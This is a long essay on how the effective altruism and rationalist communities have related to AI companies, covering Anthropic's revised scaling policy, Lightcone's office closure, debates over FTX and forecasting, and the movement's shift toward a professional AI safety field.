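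In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, separated the issue of the broken commitments from whether the new policy was better. He noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments and now considered specific promises a mistake, preferring aspirational goals. The distinction is useful because a company may have good reasons to abandon a promise, but people who took jobs there because of it still have a complaint and will reasonably trust the company's next promise less.

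Whether a pause by one company would make the world safer depends largely on how likely its competitors are to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if no company pauses, 12 percent if only Anthropic does, and 4 percent if they all do. If *p* is the chance that Anthropic's pause persuades the others, the risk after it pauses is 12 − 8*p* percent, so pausing is safer when *p* is above 25 percent. Anthropic's argument relies on *p* being very small. Its critics can reply that a public promise to pause was one of the few things that might have raised *p*.

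In his post, Karnofsky considered several such objections: that Anthropic was announcing it would be the first to defect from a possible agreement among companies, that regulators would now take companies' commitments less seriously, and that Anthropic could have waited until the last possible moment to make the change. The objection about regulators is especially hard for his defence to answer, because lawmakers can use a voluntary rule as a legal minimum only while companies follow it. One EA Forum member also rejected the idea that competition had trapped Anthropic, writing that nobody was forcing its leaders to build more powerful models and that they were making an "active and unforced decision" to make things worse.

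### Was the whole strategy a failure?

Ben Landau-Taylor, who had long moved in rationalist circles, made a broader attack in Palladium magazine in 2025, arguing that people worried about AI had helped create the industry they feared. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind early, and Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Landau-Taylor thought the same people were about to make a similar mistake in Washington. If they convinced the government that AI would decide humanity's future, he argued, it would develop the technology for the military, as it had with other powerful inventions, rather than stop it.

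He also complained that the only policy most of them agreed on was slowing AI down to "buy time", without a plan for using that time. The LessWrong user who shared the essay called it the best sociological account of the movement he had seen, though he strongly disagreed with much of it. Several commenters replied that the time was for technical research on alignment, which builds on itself in a way that political reform often doesn't. Another wrote that most policy organisations weren't seeking a pause but wanted companies to disclose more, governments to fund safety research, and countries to prepare for international agreements, all of which might be useful however fast AI developed.

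Readers most harshly criticized Landau-Taylor's claim that there was no good argument for when human-level AI might arrive. One compared this to refusing to build defences against asteroids because nobody knows when the next one will hit. His history could still be right even if he is wrong about forecasting. Readers disagreed about his warning on military development. One had made the same argument before. Another disagreed with it more than with anything else in the essay, and wished the community had not believed it ten years earlier, because the community might then have tried something that worked better. The history shows that members helped AI companies get started, but not how much later those companies would have appeared without them. The OpenAI grant is hard to judge for the same reason.

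Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had made a related criticism in 2024, arguing that the community's strategies tend to increase its own power, whatever its members intend, and that other people respond by resisting it. On this view, moving from company boards to government offices wouldn't solve the problem unless members also became more open about what they wanted. Habryka and OliviaJ had reached a similar conclusion about Washington.

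### Where people and money went

The community criticized AI companies but did not generally cut ties with them. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, left OpenAI for Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Christiano later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jade Leung, who had led governance work at OpenAI, instead became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These few cases don't establish what most safety researchers did, but they show that distrust of OpenAI was compatible with very different decisions about where to work.

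Leaving AI companies had also become easier. In its 2024 advice, 80,000 Hours noted that government institutes, nonprofits and universities offered many more ways to work on AI risk than before. Barnes reported in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that since 2025, 88 percent of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs related to transformative AI. In July 2026 he stopped posting senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because he expected transformative AI soon and thought experienced people should help prepare for it. This ties the community more closely to AI as a subject, though many of the AI-related jobs are outside AI companies.

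80,000 Hours has also changed what it asks of employees of AI companies. *What should you do next?*, a page that accompanies its video about OpenAI, tells them that they have rare influence which may soon disappear, and recommends using it. The page gives Leung and Kokotajlo, both of whom had left, as examples. It also mentions current OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had hoped to influence OpenAI through a friendly relationship with its leaders, whereas 80,000 Hours now puts more hope in employees who are willing to challenge those leaders or quit.

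Outside pressure has grown too, but it still depends on few donors. Tallinn gave millions of dollars to Conjecture. An Open Philanthropy staff member wrote on the forum that they thought more advocacy was worthwhile than the organisation should fund, because it set a higher bar and wasn't always the right donor. One forum writer estimated that fewer than 60 people in the United States worked full-time as advocates on AI governance, and wanted academic researchers to retrain as advocates. Some members have turned to electoral politics. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, by a donor to the campaign of New York politician Alex Bores, proposed building a political bloc without damaging the habits of honest argument that the rationalist community values.

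Anthropic funds some of this pressure, since its money helps Public First Action campaign for safeguards that could bind Anthropic too. Donations from its employees are also expected, so the community could come to rely more on AI companies' money even as it relies less on them for jobs.

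## Did the community stop believing in its own success and foresight?

Anyone who joins an AI company to make it safer is relying on their own judgement and that of the people who encouraged them. In 2022 many effective altruists were confident in both. After FTX collapsed, some concluded that the movement might have been doing harm for years. By 2026 others complained that it had become too timid.

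### The mood of 2022

In 2022 the Future Fund wrote on its website about building a flourishing future and backing ambitious projects. Matt Reardon, then a new careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, recalled in a 2026 EA Forum essay that press coverage that year was limited but friendly, top universities had big groups, the financial industry adored Bankman-Fried, and an effective altruist was running for Congress with a great deal of money and help. He thought any competent person with a plausible idea could get funding, move to the San Francisco Bay Area and carry it out. He regrets accepting so many excuses from the people he advised, and blames a vague feeling that it was all too good to be true.

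Habryka was much less happy. In October 2022, the month before FTX fell, he wrote that new money and status had made the Bay Area's inner circles more exclusive, and that he worried about being shut out himself. He also thought aggressive EA recruitment was displacing the rationalists. His account and that spring's posts about too much money show that the confidence was never universal. Reardon also had a reason to remember the boom fondly, since his essay introduces a project to revive local EA groups and he was hiring a co-founder for it.

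### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, EA and rationalist projects. Three organisations, including the AI safety group FAR, had their main office there. Trainees in alignment research came for two and a half months at a time. In total, between 500 and 600 people used the space, and about 100 had more or less permanent access.

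Lightcone's office rent was $70,000 a month, with another $35,000 for food and drink, $5,000 for contractors, and about $75,000 a year in staff time. One reader of the EA Forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* calculated that this came to $2.1 million over a year and a half. Lightcone replied that the total was closer to $3 million because it had rented a second floor for five or six months. That is about $1,700 a month for each person with permanent access. Lightcone had also paid about 1.5 times as much rent as it needed to, because it started in a WeWork to test whether people wanted an office and then put off signing a long lease.

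On 26 January 2023 Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told members why the offices would close on 24 March, and they later published the messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka no longer believed the assumption behind the offices, which was that the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so almost anything that helped it grow was worth doing.

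Most of his reasons came from his October list. He thought talking about the dangers of AI had mainly made people excited about building it, and that people who feared AI were responsible for a large share of the progress towards it. He expected training on human feedback to make unsafe systems look safe and to lead to products that drew more money into the field. He also thought some of the best options for avoiding extinction, such as slowing AI down, had become hard to discuss.

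He also thought the offices had done damage. They had created a social hierarchy based on things he didn't care about, and he had given in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward. But he suspected that some of his gloom was just the ordinary unhappiness of seeing his social circle become more professional, and observed that people in that position often invent sophisticated reasons for preferring the old days.

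After FTX collapsed, Habryka acted on these doubts and stepped back from building up the community. He wrote that the collapse had greatly reduced his trust in the community, and he drew a parallel with Anthropic. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to gain influence by building powerful AI and then be more careful than everyone else. That plan depended on the character of its leaders, which he thought he could judge only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. If he couldn't tell which leaders deserved trust, he couldn't know whether the people he housed and fed would end up helping the right ones. He still thought he would probably return to community building one day.

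Pace also had practical reasons. Running two sites took too much of his time, and an office is hard to experiment with because members expect it to stay as it is. He was disappointed that people in the offices had invested so little in one another. Few new projects had started there except among people who already knew each other well, and nobody had written songs about the place, which he took as a sign that they had never fully committed to it.

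Pace's larger complaint was about who benefited. For the previous year, Lightcone had invited people mainly for their good standing in the movement, such as having major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace had come to think that many of them were there for an interesting, well-paid job among nice people. One member he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about research or trying to work out how to be rewarded for it. Another person had come to the offices looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" but admitted to knowing little about Yudkowsky.

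### Was he right that the offices did harm?

One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* was startled that a post about closing an office included the claim that both communities might be "incredibly net negative". Someone from Lightcone explained that the team was still working through its views and had wanted to publish its reasoning before settling on a position.

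Several people asked how a shared office could have contributed to any of this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both existed before the offices opened and Bankman-Fried didn't need office space in Berkeley. Lightcone replied that a huge part of what the offices did was lead people to jobs at those two companies. Pace compared Lightcone to a recruitment department that may be well run but still supports a company whose chief executive is stealing money. When a reader suggested keeping out the wrong people, Pace answered that Lightcone had set out to serve the EA community and did not get to decide alone who belonged to it.

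The disagreement was partly about how much the community had sped up AI. One LessWrong commenter estimated about five years on average, while another gave only a 3 percent chance that people close to the rationalists had brought powerful AI forward by more than a decade. Neither showed how they had reached their number. David, the former Oxford philosopher, pointed out on the EA Forum that if hastening AI was the worst thing the community had done, then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other rationalist groups that Pace admired bore a large share of the blame.

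Habryka's claim that much alignment research was for show also met resistance. A LessWrong commenter guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the field mainly wanted to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka would have put all of Google DeepMind's safety work in that category. Rohin Shah, who worked there, called this "pretty wild" and listed technical projects his colleagues had worked on. Habryka said he had got the idea from conversations with Shah, who thought Habryka must have misunderstood him. Another participant suggested that they were confusing persuading other AI researchers that a problem is real with pretending to work on it. Shah readily admitted to persuading researchers and considered it useful.

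The offices helped some of the people in them. One trainee estimated that they learned alignment research more than three times as fast there as they would have somewhere without other researchers. But the closure may not have hurt these people much, because according to a LessWrong commenter, the organisations in the offices found money for a new office within weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone. If so, the closure also did little to slow the activity that worried Habryka, and mainly freed him and Pace to do something else.

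Lightcone soon returned to hosting people, and by early 2025 it was putting much of its effort into Lighthaven, a conference venue it had made out of a run-down hotel. When a reader asked what had changed, the team replied that it now charges for most things, which makes guests less inclined to flatter their hosts, and that it supports 10 to 20 carefully chosen permanent residents. Lightcone was therefore still willing to support people in the community, but it no longer treated a good reputation within the movement as sufficient reason to do so.

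### Should people who missed FTX predict the end of the world?

In November 2022 Tyler Cowen, the economist who had asked Bankman-Fried about betting the Earth, wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund's own existence, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. This made him sceptical of their ability to predict threats to humanity, which come from much more complex and distant systems. He added that many real dangers come down to "hubris and human frailty and imperfections", and that he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in finely tuned predictions.

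That same week, Cowen also cautioned EA's critics, telling readers to be suspicious of their own thinking if the scandal's first effect was to make them condemn EA, utilitarianism or crypto more strongly.

An EA Forum member replied that predicting a company's collapse and predicting what AI will do are very different tasks, so being bad at one is little evidence of being bad at the other. The member also argued that the Future Fund's staff hadn't made a bad forecast about FTX, since they had never asked whether it would collapse. In the member's view, Cowen should have warned that humanity may face dangers nobody has thought of, but longtermists had already considered that. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next century.

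But failing to ask an important question is also a failure of foresight, and arguably a worse one, since other people can at least correct a wrong estimate. The forum member noted that the Future Fund had run an open competition for project ideas and that, as far as the member knew, nobody had proposed investigating Bankman-Fried. However, the unsuccessful entry in that year's criticism contest had at least warned about crypto billionaires like him. The fund's staff could also have worried about a sudden loss of money without suspecting fraud. Reardon recalls that people already feared a crypto bubble.

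A missed disaster should lower a reader's trust less if it was hard to foresee. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the people around the Future Fund are good at spotting threats. If good spotters in their position would have missed this one 80 percent of the time and poor spotters 95 percent, the reader's confidence should fall only to 46 percent. If good spotters would have missed it just 30 percent of the time, confidence should fall to 24 percent. The first estimate is more plausible for most of the staff, because professional investors missed the threat too and lost money on FTX. The second may fit MacAskill and Beckstead better, because they had reportedly heard the 2018 warnings.

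Another critique of EA objected to separating these risks at all. It argued that a simple map of what the movement depended on would have shown how exposed it was to FTX, and that the crash would reduce research on threats to humanity for some time. This supports Cowen's preference for good institutions, since a research field that can lose much of its funding in a week is not well prepared to protect people.

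### The record on AI

Early predictions about AI offer a more direct test of the community's foresight. In 2015 a journalist went to an EA conference expecting to hear about mosquito nets and caged hens, and found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox warning that the movement could help the world's poorest people but was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he published a retraction on the EA Forum, writing that he had been plainly wrong and now had much more trust in the people who had predicted powerful AI.

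He had met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student; and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who later founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. They didn't all agree about the dangers, and two of them were not yet working on AI safety full-time, but they took seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society. He had assumed that if this were likely, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks those groups are worse at predicting the future than he had believed, or have less reason to try.

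His change of mind is more persuasive than ordinary praise because he had publicly taken the other side. But he isn't neutral, since he now works for Coefficient Giving. He was also looking back at people who had become successful, and it is easy to forget conference guests whose predictions failed. He acknowledged that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, had sometimes gone badly wrong. Forecasts written down in advance are better evidence. He cited predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. The predictions were very accurate, and their main mistake was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

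A sceptic in the comments accepted that the community had been right about how fast AI would improve, which he called a huge update for someone who had thought AI was nothing. But he doubted that the community had made AI any safer. He wrote that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and that companies would have studied how their models work anyway because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Others replied that effective altruists had helped to staff government AI institutes and organisations that test models, often for lower pay. Another commenter thought the sceptic had missed Landau-Taylor's more serious criticism, that safety advocates had helped to start the race to build AI.

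Habryka feared this too, and a good forecasting record can't rule it out. The community could have been right about AI's progress partly because some of its members were helping to bring it about.

The record also doesn't cover what worried Cowen most. The community predicted a technological trend well, but its mistakes over FTX and OpenAI were about people and institutions. MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and the OpenAI board misread its staff. Whether AI turns out well will depend on people like these as well as on how capable the models become. Readers have good reason to trust the community's forecasts of AI's capabilities, but less reason to trust its opinion of who should control AI.

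### Scott Alexander's defence

The OpenAI board crisis gave critics of effective altruism (EA) more to attack, and the blogger Scott Alexander answered them at the end of November 2023 in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. He opened by listing the insults: socialists saw effective altruists as money-obsessed capitalists, Silicon Valley saw them as authoritarian communists, opponents of AI thought they were doing publicity for AI companies, and supporters of AI thought they wanted to ban AI research forever. His subtitle mocked the idea that EA only causes boardroom drama.

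Against this, Alexander listed the movement's achievements. *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*, which draws on his list in defending the movement, cites about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria, and 25 million cases of chronic parasite infection treated. It adds that EA's advice would still be sound even if Bankman-Fried had made the movement's total effect negative, just as giving the Red Cross money that saves lives would still be good if the organization had inspired a massive fraudster.

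This is a good argument for continuing to donate to malaria charities, but it doesn't show that EA as a movement has done more good than harm. The commenter elifland made that objection when Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the EA Forum. He agreed that EA had done some really good things, but argued that most of its leaders and most involved members probably think global catastrophes matter more than anything else, and that many of them put AI first. For them, whether EA has done more good than harm depends on how it has affected those risks. Alexander later admitted a mistake, which answered part of the criticism.

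With about 8 billion people alive, raising the chance that AI kills everyone by just 0.0025 percentage points would cause about 200,000 deaths on average, even without counting future generations. That would cancel out the lives EA has saved. Lowering the risk by the same amount would double the benefit. Nobody can measure changes that small, so a member who gives AI risk this much weight can't tell from Alexander's list whether the movement has been good for the world.

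Forum commenters thought he had written the essay mostly for other people. One suggested he should have told readers to look elsewhere if they thought small changes in existential risk outweighed nearly everything else. They also thought he was trying to reassure effective altruists who had become too self-critical, though these were probably a small part of his audience.

### From a community to a field

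Reardon thinks this self-criticism did more damage than the scandal. In his view, EA fell into "mild disrepute" mostly because its own members accepted the most catastrophic account of FTX and were too ashamed to hit back at critics. He then offers a more careful explanation, in which FTX sped up two changes that had already begun.

One change was that EA was becoming more professional. In 2009 a few students could ask their friends to give away part of their income and take unusual ideas seriously. A movement with billions of dollars needs accountants, managers and political allies, and most of them don't want to become vegans or discuss decision theory. The other change was that more people in EA agreed that AI mattered more than other causes. This made hiring easier, because an accountant can keep the books of an AI charity without following an argument from global poverty through animal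 welfare to the far future.

Together these changes encouraged people to describe themselves as part of a professional AI safety "field" rather than an EA "community". The new name also distanced them from any strange opinions or living arrangements other effective altruists might have. Reardon considers this a worthwhile experiment, since a movement can't wait for everyone to adopt its philosophy. But he writes that after FTX collapsed, the experiment became "the only lifeboat in a storm", and nearly everyone joined it.

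There is good evidence that the shift began before FTX failed. AI dominated the conference that the Vox journalist attended seven years earlier. In October 2022, Habryka complained that his surroundings were becoming more professional and that people felt they needed advanced technical skills to be allowed to contribute. It is harder to say how much FTX's collapse sped up the shift, because ChatGPT was released the same month and would have drawn people towards AI, and towards colleagues from outside EA, anyway.

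The claim about shame is also hard to test. Many members told surveyors that they had stopped using the EA name, and the movement grew again in 2025 once the Centre for Effective Altruism tried to expand it, which suggests that retreat had held it back. But some people stayed silent after FTX on legal advice, and some left because they disapproved of what had happened. A more aggressive defence might have driven away more of them. One person who replied to Reardon hadn't logged in for four years because they had become disenchanted with EA in 2022. They had hoped his title was a joke, called the movement a "creepy cult", and said they probably wouldn't log on again.

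Reardon's main worry about the AI safety field is that it hires people to carry out plans without asking them to question the goal. He thinks many people in the field can't explain its central fear well. When he asks the people he most admires how they got started, they usually say they wanted to do good, read the philosopher Peter Singer or old 80,000 Hours articles, and worked out their own view of the world. But most people who have been in AI safety long enough to lead it joined when there were few other ways in, so their histories don't show that the next generation of leaders will need the same education.

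Other replies questioned whether the old community could return. One argued that a community depends on its whole history and can't be regrown once the people and circumstances have changed. Another reader pointed out that it is hard to plan an event for everyone when half the potential audience thinks AI is obviously the biggest issue and half thinks it is obviously overhyped. Reardon answered that EA should be where people go to form an opinion on such questions.

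A member who worked on other causes doubted that the movement could be both open-minded about how to do good and certain that the answer was AI. They gave the example of Forethought, a research group that MacAskill helps to lead. It once funded doctoral students from many fields to study which global problems deserve priority, and brought them to Oxford for a month. It now concentrates on the arrival of superintelligent AI. The member's values had not changed since 2022, but they found conferences less useful because so few people there could help with their work.

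The member also wrote that funding for other causes had "dried up", but another commenter showed that this was wrong. Coefficient Giving had raised its support for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $100 million to $275 million for 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had directed $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. A general careers site had listed 148 jobs in four days, only 10 of them classed as AI safety. The member accepted that large organisations were doing well but maintained that individuals had far more fellowships and grants to apply for five years earlier. The commenter disputed this too and named several current programmes.

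So the money for other causes has grown, but some of the people who work on them feel less at home, and Reardon is trying to change that. He says many programmes judge their groups by how many members take approved jobs. He plans to judge his by whether he learns anything important from them and whether their objections to his opinions impress him. That would reward the independent thinking he wants, but it would also make him the judge of who is thinking well. Rowe was alarmed to hear the excitement of 2022 again, but Reardon is glad of it and expects effective altruists to be proud of the name within a few years.
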